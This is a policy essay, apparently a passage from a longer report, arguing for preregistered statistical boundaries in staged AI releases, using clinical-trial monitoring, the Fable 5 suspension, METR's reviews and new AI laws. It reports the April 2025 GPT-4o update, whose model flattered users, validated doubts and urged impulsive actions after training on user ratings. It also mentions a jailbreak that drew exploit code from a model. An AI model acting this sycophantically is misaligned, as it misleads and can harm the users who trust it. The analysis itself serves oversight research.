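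The partner stage could add little to this evidence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that it had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June, but these were defenders Anthropic had chosen because it trusted them. Their clean record would not show what criminals might do with the model. The stage did give the software industry time to prepare. That was part of its purpose, according to Willison's (2026) summary of the company's case in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

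Neither Anthropic's account of the April decision nor its June announcement gives a numerical boundary for expanding or halting, a planned sample size or an error rate. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 comes closer, since it accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This limit applies to test results before release and does not measure harm in use. It would also need to allow for chance, because a model that answered 3 of 100 test queries would be under the limit even though its true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6 percent.

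### A halt without a boundary

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

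Access returned in stages too. According to Fortune (2026), the government first let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

One reported event had stopped a release, and nobody had agreed in advance whether such an event should count. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it.

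A halting boundary first needs a definition of this kind. The proposal does not yet set the number of jailbreaks at which a release would stop, such as one of the highest severity or three of the next-highest.

OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Like Anthropic's partners, these users are not representative of the public.

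### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review:

- Offline tests, which score a model on stored datasets before release, generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
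- In an A/B test, which compares versions among a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

No test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few subjective warnings, and it launched because users had responded well. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

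An expansion boundary based on user approval would have passed this update. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would only have required a larger test, because people did like the model. OpenAI's safety tests mainly covered harms caused by malicious users, and a boundary on those harms would probably have passed the update too.

A boundary on sycophancy could have stopped OpenAI's update with relatively little testing. Suppose the old version gives sycophantic replies in 5 percent of conversations and the new one in 8 percent, and the developer widens the release only if the posterior probability that the increase is below one percentage point is at least 0.95. With a weak prior, an accurate grader and 6,000 conversations per version, this update would almost never pass, while an update no worse than its predecessor would pass about 81 percent of the time. OpenAI had researchers working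 on related problems but had not yet made their work part of its launch process.

A rule could also have used the expert testers' warnings. Suppose one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers raise doubts about 60 percent of flawed updates but only 15 percent of sound ones. A warning then raises the probability of a serious flaw from 10 to 31 percent. A good A/B result should not lower that probability much if users also like sycophantic updates. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good.

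The approval score was also limited as evidence because training had pushed the model towards a good result on part of the A/B test. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and the test counted the same kind of rating.

### When the measured outcome improves and deaths rise

Medicine has had worse failures of this kind with surrogate outcomes, which investigators measure in place of the outcome that matters, usually because they appear sooner. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that were effective at suppressing irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly.

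The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also save lives. It randomly assigned encainide, flecainide or a placebo to 1,498 patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. If the drugs had been harmless, a difference this large would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The monitoring board ended this part of the trial in April 1989.

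Both drugs would have passed a boundary based on irregular heartbeats, and enrolling more patients would only have strengthened that result. An AI developer takes the same risk if it expands based on ratings, retention or refusal rates, because none of these is a count of harm. The developer can use a surrogate to halt early, when a false alarm does little harm, but it should base expansion on the harm itself wherever that can be counted.

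### What a data monitoring committee does

The heart trial's board was a data monitoring committee, like the one that examined Pfizer's vaccine results. Members of these committees are usually doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the treatment. A separate statistician prepares their reports. The committee sees each group's results, but the sponsor and the trial's doctors do not. This keeps interim results from influencing how doctors treat patients, and keeps people who want the trial to succeed from deciding when to check the results.

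Before the committee sees the results, investigators publicly register the trial's main outcome, and the protocol and the committee's charter set out the schedule and the boundaries. The committee treats the boundaries as guidance. It may recommend continuing after the results cross a success boundary if, for example, side effects are still unclear, or stopping for a harm that no boundary covers.

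Parts of this arrangement would suit an AI release. A developer could register its rule before a stage begins and hide from graders which version produced each conversation. Full blinding is less practical because engineers need the logs to repair faults, but the developer could still keep the launch team from running the boundary calculation.

### Outside review of Anthropic

Review by outside evaluators is the nearest thing AI has to such a committee. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

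Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) grades many of its claims in words. It calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with arguments that rate it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reader cannot compare these terms with a numerical tolerance. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. It adds that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. A record with no detected incidents from those months would be weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

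In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

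Later reviews had better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team's six members could publish their conclusions without a company veto. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. So two well-informed parties could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold set in advance. Such disagreement is much less likely when the threshold is a count.

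| | Trial monitoring committee | METR's reviews of Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At each look, before the sponsor decides | About three to four months after the date assessed |
| Evidence | Unblinded results for every group | In October, the internal risk report; in November, extensive private data |
| Criterion | Numerical boundaries set in advance | The developer's thresholds and risk ratings |
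| Power | Recommends stopping or continuing | Publishes its findings |

Anthropic gave METR access to evidence, but redacted most of what METR found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. A clinical trial's monitoring committee also keeps its data confidential, but a drug regulator later receives the full results.

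SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic socially to count as independent and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its published disagreements with Anthropic show that it can criticise the company, but not that it has authority the company cannot revoke. A trial committee is also formally only advisory, but a sponsor that ignored its advice would have to explain why to the regulator.

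### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now cover large developers, and none of the duties below is a statistical criterion for release.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories also commit to defining which risks they accept, monitoring models after release and reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk.

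California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

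Some of these regimes set a numerical threshold for severity. The definition of catastrophic risk that Anthropic uses for regulatory compliance includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold specifies how bad an event must be, but not how probable it may be before a developer has to stop. The FDA, by contrast, expects drug sponsors to specify a success criterion in advance.

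California's approach may even discourage developers from committing to numerical limits. Prosecutors could more easily tell whether a developer had kept a promise to halt after three defined harms than a promise to act "as appropriate."

### Fixed rules or judgement?

The best argument for fixed rules is that the people who decide on a launch usually want it to happen. OpenAI, for example, overrode expert warnings. Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip everywhere at once, while a fixed tolerance would not change.

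Defenders of judgement can point to the same launch, because the testers noticed something no metric had captured. A rule covers only the harms its writers thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a field that still lacks stable scientific consensus. Another example is the Coronary Drug Project, a large American heart trial that began in the 1960s. Deaths on the drug clofibrate were low enough to pass the usual 5 percent test several times in the early years. The committee let the trial continue, and after five years 20.0 percent of patients on clofibrate had died, against 20.9 percent on placebo. But a boundary calibrated for repeated looks might well have kept the trial going too, so the example supports judgement less than it seems to.

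A developer can combine a stopping rule with expert judgement by letting experts delay an expansion the rule allows but never permit one it does not. Their vetoes can only remove expansions, so the chance of false expansion stays at or below its limit. Vetoes also reduce power when experts block safe systems. If a rule would pass 85 percent of safe systems and experts wrongly block one in five of those, only 68 percent get a wider release.

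Crossing the halting boundary should pause the release automatically, and people should also be free to pause it sooner. A committee outside the launch team would then decide whether to resume, and it would need access to the logs without asking the company for permission each time.

The developer's staff are best placed to collect the data, because they know the system and can act within minutes. But they should not be the only ones to calculate whether the data have crossed a boundary. An outside committee could repeat the calculation from the registered rule and publish any decision to depart from that rule. The auditors that Illinois will require could check whether the developer had followed the rule.
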